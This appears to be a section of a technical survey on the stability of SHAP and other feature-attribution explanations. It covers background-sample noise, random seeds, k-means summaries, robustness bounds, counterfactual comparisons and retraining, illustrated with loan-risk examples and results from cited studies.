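The applicant's card use scores 0.24 when compared with most background rows and zero when compared with heavy card users, so its average score depends on which rows are sampled. With 100 sampled rows, the interval around the exact score runs from about 0.187 to 0.221. Late payments score 0.20 against every row, which is inside that interval, so a rerun with a different sample can change which of the two features ranks higher.

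The interval requires no extra Shapley computations because it uses the spread of the scores already computed for the average. If the software draws a fresh random feature order for each background row, that spread reflects error from sampling coalitions as well as from sampling background rows.

The noise can be much larger than in the loan example. Merrick and Taly explained a model's forecast of 210 bicycle rentals in a particular hour. With 100 reference records, time of day scored −10 rentals, with an interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1, so the first estimate probably had the wrong sign. When the forecast was compared with one reference record at a time, time of day had the largest absolute score of any feature in more than 60 per cent of comparisons. It raised the forecast relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others, so these large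 effects nearly cancelled in the average. A feature like this needs many reference records, which can't be seen from its small average score.

### Measuring the difference between two runs

Hwang and colleagues compared repeated runs with three kinds of measure. The first is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between two lists of scores:

$$\lVert\phi-\phi'\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i(\phi_i-\phi'_i)^2}$$

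In the loan example, one 100-row sample has 14 heavy card users and another has 18. Card use scores 0.206 with the first sample and 0.197 with the second, short history scores 0.068 and 0.071, and late payments score 0.20 with both. The distance between the two sets of scores is only 0.01, but the top feature changes from card use to late payments.

The second measure is the Jaccard distance between the two top-$k$ lists, which ignores the order of features within each list. It is one minus the fraction of features in either list that appear in both. For a top three, it is 0 if the lists contain the same features, 0.5 if one feature differs, 0.8 if two differ and 1 if all three do.

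Rank-biased overlap, the third measure, takes order into account and gives more weight to the top. Let $A_\ell$ be the share of features that the two rankings have in common among their first $\ell$ places. For $d$ features, Hwang and colleagues calculated

$$S = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\ell-1}A_\ell + p^d, \qquad p = 1-\frac1d$$

and reported $1-S$, which is zero for identical rankings. With three features, swapping the first two gives 1/3, while swapping the last two gives 1/9.

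Hwang and colleagues judged whether a distance was large by comparing it with distances between randomly generated explanations. They generated scores by randomly dividing a total of 0.4 among the features, and rankings by shuffling a common order by a controlled amount. They varied the settings and used the lowest average distance as the threshold. With ten features, their formula gives a threshold of about 0.125 for the distance between scores, more than ten times the distance between the two loan samples. For the top three features, the threshold was so low that any change in which features were included exceeded it.

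### Reruns on four datasets

The experiments used two datasets on credit, one on income and one on diabetes. German Credit has 988 loan applicants, while Give Me Some Credit has 45,000 borrowers, of whom 6.7 per cent became seriously delinquent within two years. On each dataset the researchers trained a decision tree, a random forest, a boosted-tree model (XGBoost) and two neural networks. They kept each trained model fixed and explained its prediction for every person in a held-out test set five times, drawing a new background sample of 100 rows each time, which gave ten pairs of explanations to compare per person.

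One run of Kernel SHAP for the 9,000 test borrowers in Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person. Each explanation used up to 1,024 coalitions and a background of 100 rows, which required up to 102,400 model evaluations. A background of that size is common in the SHAP package's own tutorials. The four reruns needed to measure how much the explanations varied took about four more days.

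The table gives the results for the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tabular data, with randomly drawn backgrounds.

| Dataset | Features | Pairs of runs with different leading features | People whose five runs did not all agree on the leading feature | Pairs with different top threes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 4.4% | 8.1% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 5.9% | 11.4% | 30% |
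| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 42.9% | 67.7% | 49% |

On all four datasets, 0% of pairs (after rounding) had scores further apart than the random threshold. A developer who checked only the distance between scores would have concluded that the explanations were stable, even though half of the top-three lists on Give Me Some Credit changed between runs.

The top feature can be fairly stable even when the features ranked below it are not. In the German Credit dataset, the top two features differed in 14 per cent of pairs of explanations, the top three in 26 per cent and the top five in 46 per cent, averaged over four ways of choosing the background data. A lender that reports more reasons is therefore more likely to report a different set if it reruns the method.

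Dataset size alone does not explain why Give Me Some Credit did so much worse. The income data has only slightly more records, but its top three changed in just 24 per cent of pairs. Hwang and colleagues suggest that several features had small, similar scores, so slight noise reordered them, but they did not measure the gaps between neighbouring features' scores for individual people. Their explanation fits the loan example, where the scores that change places differ by 0.004. The choice of model also mattered. Across all five models and three sampling methods, the share of changed top threes on Give Me Some Credit ranged from 10 to 65 per cent.

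Hwang and colleagues attribute only part of this variation to the background rows. Kernel SHAP also samples coalitions when it cannot evaluate them all, and they found that its seed setting did not control that sampling. The problem affects German Credit most, because its 16 features form 65,536 coalitions. Ten or fewer features form at most 1,024 coalitions, few enough to evaluate in full, so the result for Give Me Some Credit is better evidence about the effect of background rows.

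They also describe their thresholds as reference points rather than statistical tests, so exceeding one does not prove that a difference is significant or harmful. The rates for changed leading features do not use a threshold.

Conditional Shapley values also changed between runs. On the diabetes data, the top-ranked feature differed in 5.2 per cent of pairs for the FT-Transformer and 5.8 per cent for the other neural network, compared with 7.1 and 9.0 per cent for marginal values in the same test. The two estimators used different sampling settings, so conditioning itself may not explain the lower rates.

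The lists changed far more when there were many features. Hwang and colleagues also explained predictions for 84 heart patients using 278 features. Each explanation kept only ten features with non-zero scores, a limit that the current version of SHAP applies by default. Two runs for the same patient typically shared about five of their ten features. The leading feature differed in 34 to 38 per cent of pairs of runs, and the top three differed in 78 to 84 per cent.

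### A confident prediction with no stable reason

Hwang and colleagues compared the stability of explanations for confident predictions (above 0.9 or below 0.1) and uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Explanations of uncertain predictions were generally less stable, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations of confident predictions were less stable for several models.

In their most striking case, the FT-Transformer gave an applicant in German Credit a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk in every run, but the top three features changed. In one run they were the amount of credit, existing loans and the length of the loan. In another they were savings, the state of the applicant's current account and credit history. The table summarises all five runs.

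| Feature | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Current account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan length | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing loans | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

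The top three features changed in all ten pairs of runs, and no feature appeared in the top three more than three times. Existing loans ranked second in one run and as low as eleventh in another. With only one run, the lender could have told the applicant that existing loans were a main reason for the refusal, even though that feature's typical score was close to zero.

This applicant is an extreme case. Hwang and colleagues call a feature stable if it ranks among the top three in at least four of five runs, a cut-off they offer only as an illustration. The median applicant in German Credit had three stable features, while this one had none. Some of the variation must also come from coalition sampling, since each run evaluated fewer than 2 per cent of the coalitions.

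### Drawing more rows

On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced the share of explanations whose top three features changed between runs from 49 to 19 per cent. With 16 times as many rows, the noise should fall to a quarter of its earlier level, but the share of changed explanations fell only to about two-fifths. A 24-hour run would also take about 16 days.

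For the two smaller datasets, the researchers could use every training record. The disagreement on the diabetes data then rounded to zero, as expected if the choice of records had caused it. On German Credit, 9 to 13 per cent of the neural networks' top-three feature lists still changed, because the method was still sampling coalitions of features.

In *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) had already questioned the usual advice to draw 100 background rows. They trained a small neural network to predict deaths in intensive care and explained 13,476 admissions. For each background size from 100 to 1,000 rows, they drew 100 different backgrounds and recalculated all the scores.

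If background sampling causes the variation, using ten times as many background rows should reduce the variance of the scores about tenfold. The results were close to this. When the number of rows rose from 100 to 1,000, the variance fell by a median factor of 13, ranging from 5 to 23 across features.

They also ranked the features by total importance across all patients and divided each ranking into quarters. At 1,000 rows, each quarter contained nearly the same features from run to run, with an average overlap of 0.92 out of 1. The exact order was less stable. A score based on matching neighbouring pairs of features, borrowed from machine translation evaluation, rose from 0.43 at 100 rows to 0.64 at 1,000.

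The quarters containing the most and least important features were steadier than the two in the middle, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that SHAP ranks features at either end more reliably. Part of this pattern comes from the measure, because a middle quarter can exchange features with two neighbouring quarters, while the first and last can do so with only one. The study also covered a single dataset and network, and it used an explainer designed for neural networks rather than a model-agnostic one.

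Rankings averaged over many predictions can be much steadier than individual explanations. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of cement-like materials, averaged the size of each feature's scores over a whole test set and over ten ways of splitting the data. The rankings barely changed between 50 and 200 background rows. This supports using small backgrounds for an overview of a model, but it is weak evidence that they are enough to explain a single prediction, because averaging can hide errors in individual explanations.

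### Choosing more representative rows

A random sample of 100 customers can easily contain 11 or 19 heavy card users instead of 15. Choosing customers so that the sample resembles the whole file would avoid much of this error without more model evaluations.

Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, proposed a method of this kind called Compress Then Explain. It selects the background by kernel thinning, an algorithm that looks for a small subset of records whose averages match those of the full data. It judges the match by the maximum mean discrepancy:

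$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{\lVert h\rVert\le 1}\bigl|\mathbb{E}_P[h(X)]-\mathbb{E}_Q[h(X)]\bigr|$$

Here $P$ is the full dataset, $Q$ is the subset, and $h$ ranges over a large family of smooth functions. The discrepancy is the largest difference between the average of any $h$ over $P$ and its average over $Q$. A coalition's value is also an average over background rows, so a subset with a small discrepancy should give nearly the same value as the full dataset. Baniecki and colleagues proved, for smoothed versions of the two datasets, that the error in any coalition's value is at most the discrepancy times the largest output the model can produce.

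In tests on five datasets, the method reduced the average error of SHAP and a related measure of overall importance by 20 to 45 per cent compared with random rows, and the error varied about half as much between repeats. Selecting 128 rows from 20,000 took less than a second. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, Kernel SHAP's error fell by 39 per cent. Random-sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, so matching that improvement would take about 2.7 times as many random rows. This agrees with the overall finding that random sampling needs two to three times as many model evaluations for the same accuracy.

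Reducing noise by 39 per cent would still leave many close rankings uncertain. In the loan example, it would lower the chance of naming the wrong top feature from a third to about a quarter.

Hwang and colleagues found a similar limit on real data. On Give Me Some Credit, Compress Then Explain reduced the share of pairs with different leading features from 42.9 per cent with random rows to 32.0 per cent. It slightly increased the share on German Credit, to 4.9 per cent, and on the diabetes data, to 7.3 per cent. The two teams' results are compatible because Baniecki and colleagues mainly measured the size of the errors, and smaller errors can still reorder features whose scores are nearly equal.

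### K-Means summaries

For larger problems, the SHAP documentation suggests a k-means summary, which sorts the records into $K$ clusters and represents each by the average of its members. The software then rounds each coordinate of that average to the nearest value that occurs in the data. Repeated runs usually find similar clusters, so Hwang and colleagues saw very little variation between runs.

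The centres can still misrepresent the customers. Suppose 30 per cent of the lender's customers are heavy card users and the summary has only one centre. The average card-use value is 0.3, which rounds to 0, so the centre is (0,0,0). Card use then scores 0.24 and ranks first in every run. Against the whole file it scores only 0.168, so late payments, at 0.20, should rank first.

Two centres would represent this simple file perfectly if each were weighted by the size of its cluster. Kernel SHAP does this, but in the set-up that Hwang and colleagues tested, the package's permutation-based estimator weighted all centres equally. With 15 per cent heavy users, equal weighting would count them as half of the background. Card use would then score 0.12 instead of 0.204, and late payments would wrongly rank first, again in every run.

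Real files have many more kinds of customer than a summary has centres. A centre can also have a combination of values that no customer has. In a model with curves or thresholds, the output for an average customer differs from the average of the customers' outputs.

Hwang and colleagues compared each method with a reference explanation that used all the training records and the same number of coalitions. On Give Me Some Credit, the k-means scores were three to eight times further from the reference than scores from random rows or Compress Then Explain. For the decision tree, the top three features differed from the reference in 89 per cent of comparisons with k-means, 16 per cent with Compress Then Explain and 6 per cent with random rows. Scores from random rows varied more between runs, but their top three features usually matched the reference.

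The k-means results for neural networks were similar but are weaker evidence, because some of those models' outputs differed between the sampled runs and the reference run. The background may therefore not account for all of the change in the explanations. The decision tree did not have this problem.

A k-means summary changes the baseline for the explanation, so these differences are not errors if the lender meant to compare the applicant with the cluster centres. But a lender that uses k-means only to save time presumably still wants to compare the applicant with its customers. Agreement between runs doesn't show how much the summary has changed the attributions. The lender could measure this by explaining even a few applicants once against the full data.

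Baniecki and colleagues tested a variant of clustering that uses actual records as centres. It did not consistently match the full data better than random sampling, and it often led to larger errors in the explanations. *EMS Coreset* (2026), a later paper on better summaries, compares 64-point backgrounds with the full training set and reports both the average error and the largest error in any score. The largest error is more relevant to an applicant who receives only one explanation.

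### Fixing the random seed

Software generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed produces the same sequence. The sampling function in the SHAP package draws 100 rows by default and sets the seed to 0. Two analysts who run it on the same file therefore get the same background sample and may never notice that a different 100 rows would change the result.

In the loan example, about a third of all seeds produce a background sample that wrongly ranks late payments first. If seed 0 is one of them, every rerun will repeat the mistake. Every applicant with the same record will also get the wrong leading reason, because all of them are compared with the same unrepresentative sample. If the lender drew fresh background rows for each applicant, about two-thirds would receive the right one.

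*Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* (Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues, 2026) uses Kernel SHAP to explain predictions of arm swelling after breast-cancer radiotherapy, with a fixed seed, 30 background patients and 300 coalitions for a model with 79 features. Rerunning the analysis with the same seed would compare every patient with the same 30 people, so it could not show how much the scores depend on which 30 were chosen.

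An analyst who fixes the seed can also choose one that gives the explanation they want. Someone who tried five seeds on the loan applicant would have an 86 per cent chance of finding at least one that ranked late payments first. Baniecki and colleagues mention this kind of "random seed/state hacking" as a risk in research, and suggest that a more stable method would reduce the opportunity for it.

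Fixing the random seed does not guarantee identical results. In version 0.42, the SHAP package switched from sampling rows with replacement to sampling them without replacement, and according to its documentation, the same seed may give different results before and after the change. Adding a customer to the file can also change which rows a seed selects. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, Kernel SHAP's seed setting did not control coalition sampling, so two runs with identical settings could still differ when the model had many features.

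A recorded seed is still useful for audits because it lets someone else reproduce the explanation an applicant received. To find out whether that explanation is accurate, the lender has to vary the seed. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting how the scores and ranks vary over several runs instead of presenting one run as the explanation. Averaging the runs also improves the estimate. If the software evaluates every coalition, the average of five attributions from separate 100-row samples gives the same scores as one attribution against all 500 rows. For the loan applicant, this would lower the chance of naming the wrong leading feature from 33 to about 14 per cent.

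## Small changes to the input and retrained models

When the applicant's record changes or the lender retrains the model, the exact scores can change too, and both the old and new scores can be right.

### The local stability ratio

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure of how quickly an attribution changes as the input changes. If $\phi(x)$ is the attribution for input $x$, the local stability ratio is

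$$\hat L(x) = \max_{0<\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\epsilon} \frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_2}{\lVert x-x'\rVert_2}$$

A ratio of 5 means that the scores move five times as far as the input does, for the worst input within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, the search covers only real records close to $x$.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained random forests on standard datasets. For each of a sample of test records, they searched for the nearby input whose explanation differed most. Some almost identical inputs had considerably different LIME and SHAP explanations. In another test, they added a little noise to images of handwritten digits. The classifier's predicted probability barely changed, but some explanations, including LIME's, changed greatly. Overall, the model-agnostic methods were less stable than methods that use a model's gradients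 (the slopes of its output with respect to each input).

Estimation error can inflate these ratios, because the formula divides by a small distance. In the earlier example, two background samples gave one loan applicant scores 0.01 apart. If two applicants' records differ by 0.001, that noise alone produces a ratio of 10. To isolate the effect of the input, the software has to use the same background rows and coalitions for both records.

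The ratio also depends on units, since measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars reduces the distance between the same two people. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say no single value is ideal and use the ratio only to compare methods.

### Should similar people get similar explanations?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give two reasons for wanting a low ratio. An explanation valid around a point should stay roughly constant near it. People may also use an explanation to predict what the model would do with a slightly different input, which works only if the explanation changes slowly. Fairness is also a concern for loans, because two applicants with nearly identical records would expect nearly identical reasons.

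A model with a sharp threshold cannot meet that expectation. In the loan example, suppose high card use (U) means using at least 50 per cent of the card limit. Two applicants have late payments (L) and a short credit history (H), but one uses 49.9 per cent of their limit and the other 50.1 per cent. The table gives their exact scores against the reference record with no risk factors.

| Card use | Predicted risk | L | U | H |
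|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 50.1% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The scores move by 0.247 while card use, as a share of the limit, moves by 0.002, so the ratio is about 124. It grows without limit as the two applicants get closer to the threshold. No attribution that satisfies the efficiency axiom could avoid a jump, because the scores have to add up to 0.20 for one applicant and 0.50 for the other. With $d$ features and a fixed background, the scores must move by at least

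$$\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\sqrt d}$$

which is 0.17 here. An explanation that stayed the same across the threshold would be wrong for at least one of the two applicants.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola partly address this problem by asking for stability only when the prediction barely changes. But exact scores can jump even when the prediction stays the same. Suppose another model gives everyone a base risk of 0.10. It adds 0.30 for late payments if the credit file is at least two years old, and 0.30 for high card use if the file is newer. An applicant with both problems has a risk of 0.40 whether their file is 23 or 24 months old. Compared with an applicant who has an old file and neither problem, late payments score 0.30 at 24 months and card use scores zero. At 23 months, late payments and card use score 0.15 each. The scores change because the model uses different information on either side of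 the two-year cutoff.

Some researchers define stability more narrowly. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) contrasts the similar-inputs definition with one that requires attributions to stay nearly the same only when the features that vary slightly are unimportant. The narrower definition excludes the first example, where card use clearly matters, but the second is harder to classify. File age scores zero at both 23 and 24 months, so it would seem unimportant judging by the scores, yet it determines which of the other features the model uses.

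Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not, and conclude that it depends on the purpose. A developer looking for faults needs an exact account of what influenced the output, including erratic influences. Someone trying to understand the underlying phenomenon needs the features that the model uses consistently. A declined loan applicant's needs are closer to the developer's, because the erratic part of the model may have caused the rejection. If a lender finds abrupt jumps in its decisions unacceptable, it can train a smoother model, since smoothing only the explanation would leave the jumps in place.

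### Guarantees for smooth models

If a model has no sharp jumps, its attributions cannot have any either, as long as the method replaces absent features in a suitable way. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved this for a family of methods that includes Shapley values. They assume that the model is *Lipschitz*, meaning that its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input. For the baseline and marginal value functions, the result is

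$$\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert_2 \le 2\sqrt d\,L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert_2$$

To prove this, let $\delta$ be the distance between the two inputs. Each coalition's value is an average of model outputs with the same substitutes for both inputs, so it changes by at most $L\delta$. A Shapley value is a weighted average of differences between two coalition values, so each score changes by at most $2L\delta$. The Euclidean distance between the two vectors of $d$ scores is therefore at most $2\sqrt d\,L\delta$.

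The bound can be very loose. In a linear model with 25 features, each with a weight of 0.04, $L$ is 0.2. The bound then allows the scores to move twice as far as the input, but they move only 0.04 times as far, so the bound is 50 times too large. Lin and colleagues call their results conservative. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* proves that its own similar bound holds with equality for a particular one-feature model, so no tighter version can hold for every model without further assumptions.

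Conditional attributions have a weaker guarantee because a change in the applicant's values also changes which records count as similar. Lin and colleagues replace $L$ with $L + 2BM$, where $B$ is the largest output the model can produce and $M$ limits how quickly the distribution of the absent features can change. Their formula for normally distributed features gives an $M$ of about 1.54 when two standardised features have a correlation of 0.9 and the rest are independent. With $L = 0.2$ and $B = 1$, the bound is about 16 times larger than for marginal attributions.

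A sharp threshold has no finite $L$, so the guarantee does not apply to decision trees or to the loan model above. For neural networks, it suggests using weight decay, a training penalty on large weights that tends to lower $L$. Lin and colleagues found that networks trained with more weight decay had steadier Shapley values on wine-quality data and images of digits.

Other guarantees relax the assumptions or change the method. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, work with the probability that a model is smooth locally, so a few jumps do not rule out a guarantee for most pairs of similar people. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) covers a variant of LIME called C-LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradients over noisy copies of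 the input. For both, the attribution changes by at most

$$\frac{\text{steepest gradient of the model}}{2\sigma}$$

times the change in the input, where $\sigma$ is the width of the noise. Doubling the width halves the bound, whatever the number of features. As with ordinary LIME, a wider neighbourhood also changes what the scores measure.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for certifying a property called soft stability. The algorithm works with any attribution method and needs only the model's outputs. Earlier certificates relied on heavily smoothed classifiers and were often too conservative to be useful.

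### Comparing applicants with their counterfactuals

Random noise can produce records that no applicant would have. *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals* (Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang, 2026) instead compares each person's record with counterfactuals, which are altered versions of that record that would receive a different decision.

The study generates plausible counterfactuals with DiCE, using several random seeds, then pools them, removes duplicates and keeps the $K$ nearest to the original record. It computes SHAP values for that record and each counterfactual against the same background, and measures how far each feature's score shifts. The tests cover four tabular datasets used to test fairness, and logistic regression, a neural network, and single, boosted and bagged decision trees. The study also compares stability between groups of people and identifies the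 features that most often drive the shifts.

The shared background removes one source of noise, but not all of the remaining shift is fragility. A counterfactual has a different prediction by construction, so its scores must add up to a different total. Käsbohrer and colleagues explain the log-odds. If the applicant's risk is 0.80 and the counterfactual's is 0.49, the log-odds fall from 1.39 to −0.04, so the scores must fall by 1.43 in total. With ten features, the distance between the two attributions is then at least 0.45, even for a perfectly smooth model.

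The word "fragility" can be misleading, as logistic regression shows. The model's log-odds are linear, so against a fixed background the score of feature $i$ shifts by exactly $\beta_i\,(x'_i - x_i)$ between an input $x$ and its counterfactual $x'$. A feature's score therefore changes only if the feature itself does, and a large shift means only that the feature changed a lot or has a large weight.

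One way to isolate the part of the shift that the change in the prediction doesn't account for is to add up the absolute shifts in the scores and subtract the size of that change. In the 50 per cent threshold example, the scores shift by 0.24 and 0.06, which equals the 0.30 change in the predicted risk, so there is no excess. In the file-age example, the scores also shift by 0.30 in total, but the prediction doesn't change, so the whole shift is excess. The excess measures how much the contributions of the features change between the two records beyond what the change in the prediction requires, so it is not an error.

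People far from the decision boundary need larger alterations to cross it, so their scores usually shift more. If one group has more such people than another, its explanations will look less stable even if the model treats similar records the same way. Käsbohrer and colleagues report each person's distance to the boundary alongside the shifts, which helps readers check for this.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

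Retraining changes the model while the applicant stays the same. Two models can be equally accurate but rely on different features, which is called *model multiplicity*. This is common when features carry overlapping information, because a training algorithm can then reach the same accuracy using different combinations of them.

The customer file with a duplicate column is an extreme case. Column D always equals U, so a model that uses U and a model that uses D in the same way make identical predictions for every customer. The first model's marginal scores, computed against the whole file, are 0.135 for U and zero for D, and the second model's are the reverse. Retraining with a different random seed could switch the lender from one model to the other without changing accuracy.

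Lin and colleagues also bounded the effect of changing the model from $f$ to $f'$:

$$\lVert\phi(f,x)-\phi(f',x)\rVert_2 \le 2\sqrt d\,\max|f-f'|$$

For conditional attributions, the maximum covers only inputs that can occur in the data. The two models agree on those inputs, so U and D each keep a score of 0.065 under both. For marginal and baseline attributions, the maximum also covers records where U and D differ, and the models' outputs for those records can be 0.30 apart. Conditional scores are better protected against this kind of retraining because they don't reflect a real difference in how the two models work, though their guarantee against changes in the input is weaker.

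*EvoXplain* (2025) treats explanations from repeatedly trained models as samples and checks whether they form one group or several. If half of the retrained models use U and half use D, for example, averaging their attributions gives U and D about 0.068 each, which describes none of the individual models. By linearity, though, this average is the exact attribution for an ensemble that averages the models' predictions. A lender can therefore report the average if it uses the ensemble, but should report a model's own scores if it uses only that model.

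The Bank of England working paper *Deep learning model fragility: implications for financial stability regulation* warns that multiplicity could also let staff pick whichever explanation seems most likely to pass internal review, and that loan applicants might be rejected for arbitrary reasons.

### A hundred models of credit-card default

Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, measured the effect of the training seed on SHAP, using a public dataset of 30,000 credit-card accounts in Taiwan. They trained 100 XGBoost models with the same settings but different random seeds to predict whether an account would default the next month. Splitting categories into yes-or-no columns gave 79 features, and each tree used a random 80 per cent of them.

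The models were almost equally good at ranking accounts by risk. The probability that a model gave a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter ranged from 0.774 to 0.781. Lin and Wang then ranked the features in each model by their average absolute SHAP value across accounts. They used TreeSHAP, so coalition sampling did not cause variation, unlike in some of the tests by Hwang and colleagues, which kept the model fixed.

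They compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the models rank the features identically and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common:

$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of features, $m$ is the number of models, $R_i$ is the sum of feature $i$'s ranks and $\bar R$ is the average of those sums. The journal version of *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* gives these results:

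| Features | Kendall's W |
|---|---|
| All 79 | 0.98 |
| The five highest-ranked | 0.93 |
| The six whose ranks varied most | 0.34 |

The account's credit limit ranked first in 96 of the 100 models and second in the other four. The lowest-ranked features were just as stable. The most variable feature, an indicator that the customer used revolving credit in a particular month, took 25 different positions, from 15th to 61st. Lin and Wang suggest that moderately useful features can take each other's place in the trees, so a small change early in training can determine which of them the model uses.

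The overall figure of 0.98 doesn't show that the top ten features keep a stable order. If 80 features always stayed in the same blocks of ten, but the order within each block varied randomly between models, Kendall's W would still be about 0.98, because most pairs of features are in different blocks. The figure of 0.93 for the top five is better evidence of stability. The 0.34 exaggerates the instability of moderately important features, because the researchers picked those six for having the most variable ranks.

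These rankings are also averages over thousands of accounts, so the main reasons for one customer's score could vary much more.

Lin and Wang recommend extra testing before a lender uses moderately important features in explanations to customers, and advise against using unstable ones. Following this advice would make the reasons more consistent, but it could also hide a real reason for an applicant's score if the model in use relied heavily on an unstable feature for that applicant.

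### Retraining on shifted data

Lenders usually retrain a model because they have new data, not to try another random seed. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) describes a loan applicant who learns that a low salary was the main reason for a refusal and works to raise it. By the time the applicant reapplies, the lender has updated its model and the credit score matters most.

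They trained neural networks on three datasets, then changed the data and retrained from the same starting weights. For national life expectancy, the first model used data from before 2012 and the second used all years. For home-equity loans (HELOC) and personal income (Adult), they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training records. They compared the top features before and after, counting a feature as the same only if the sign of its score also matched.

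| Data | Method | Average overlap of top threes | Same top three | Same top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | LIME | 69% | 27% | 6% |
| Life expectancy | Kernel SHAP | 58% | 13% | 5% |
| HELOC | LIME | 63% | 18% | 7% |
| HELOC | Kernel SHAP | 64% | 19% | 9% |
| Adult | LIME | 95% | 86% | 84% |
| Adult | Kernel SHAP | 88% | 65% | 32% |

On the loan data, about four in five predictions had a different top three after retraining. The top three changed much less often on the income data, partly because it has only six features and so fewer possible lists. With Kernel SHAP, retraining on the loan data mostly changed which features ranked highest, and seldom changed whether an important feature raised or lowered the score. For 91 per cent of predictions, every feature in either top three had the same sign in both models.

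LIME and Kernel SHAP can also change when rerun on the same model, so these figures probably include some sampling noise. After the same kind of retraining, SmoothGrad kept the same top three features for at least 90 per cent of predictions on every dataset. Meyer and colleagues suggest that SmoothGrad is more stable because it averages over a neighbourhood. The choice of explanation method can therefore affect stability as much as the retraining does. However, SmoothGrad needs the model's gradients and measures something different from SHAP.

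The study also examined how to train models whose explanations last longer. Under simplifying assumptions, Meyer and colleagues proved that the change in a network's weights $\theta$ satisfies

$$\lVert\theta_2-\theta_1\rVert_2 \le \sqrt{\frac{L\,\Delta}{\gamma}} + C$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between the old and new datasets, $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay, $L$ measures the first model's sensitivity to its inputs and $C$ is a small constant. Smaller changes in the weights in turn limit the change in the gradients. Multiplying the weight decay by ten divides the first term by about three.

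The experiments agreed with the direction of this result. On the life-expectancy data, the average change in the gradients after full retraining was 0.295 without weight decay, 0.150 with weight decay of 0.001, and 0.003 with weight decay of 0.01. Strong weight decay also makes a model flatter, so part of the drop may come from smaller gradients. The top-five lists also became more stable, which a uniform shrinking of the gradients could not explain. Replacing the network's sharp-cornered activation functions with smooth ones also helped, as did fine-tuning the old model instead of retraining from scratch. Most comparisons were between models of similar accuracy, so a lender may be able to get steadier explanations with little loss of accuracy.

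### Attributions as distributions

If retraining can change the scores, researchers can report a distribution of scores instead of a single list. *RoSHAP* (Xiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for this with 72 leukaemia samples and 7,129 gene measurements. Models trained on three different splits of the data all classified the test samples perfectly, but their three most important genes differed. A laboratory that followed up only the genes from one split could waste money on tests.

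Their method repeatedly draws a new training set from the data at random, with repeats allowed, refits the model and recalculates the SHAP values. For each run it adds up the absolute scores of feature $j$ over the records left out of training. It then ranks features by

$$\text{RoSHAP}_j = (1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

where $P_{0j}$ is the share of runs in which the total is zero, $m_j$ is the median of the other totals and $s_j$ is the standard deviation across all runs. A feature that every run uses, with a median of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, gets 80. One with a higher median of 30, but a standard deviation of 15 and a total of zero in a fifth of runs, gets only 48.

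In a simulation with 1,000 features, ten of them informative, an ordinary single run ranked four of the ten in its top 12 and gave the strongest one a score of zero. RoSHAP ranked eight in the top 12, whether it used 1,000 refits or ten. This is good evidence that RoSHAP finds informative features more reliably than a single run does. But its ranking describes a dataset and a training procedure, so it doesn't show which features a lender's current model used in a particular applicant's case.

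Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, calculate a range for each person's scores without refitting. They keep a decision tree's splits fixed and ask how the scores could change if a few more training records arrived with unknown outcomes. If $n$ of the $N$ training records in a leaf belong to the predicted class, adding $m$ records could move the leaf's output anywhere between

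$$\frac{n}{N+m} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{n+m}{N+m}$$

For a fixed tree, each Shapley value is a weighted sum of the leaf outputs. A simple algorithm can therefore find the worst way to distribute the new records by adding them one at a time, each to the leaf where it changes the score most.

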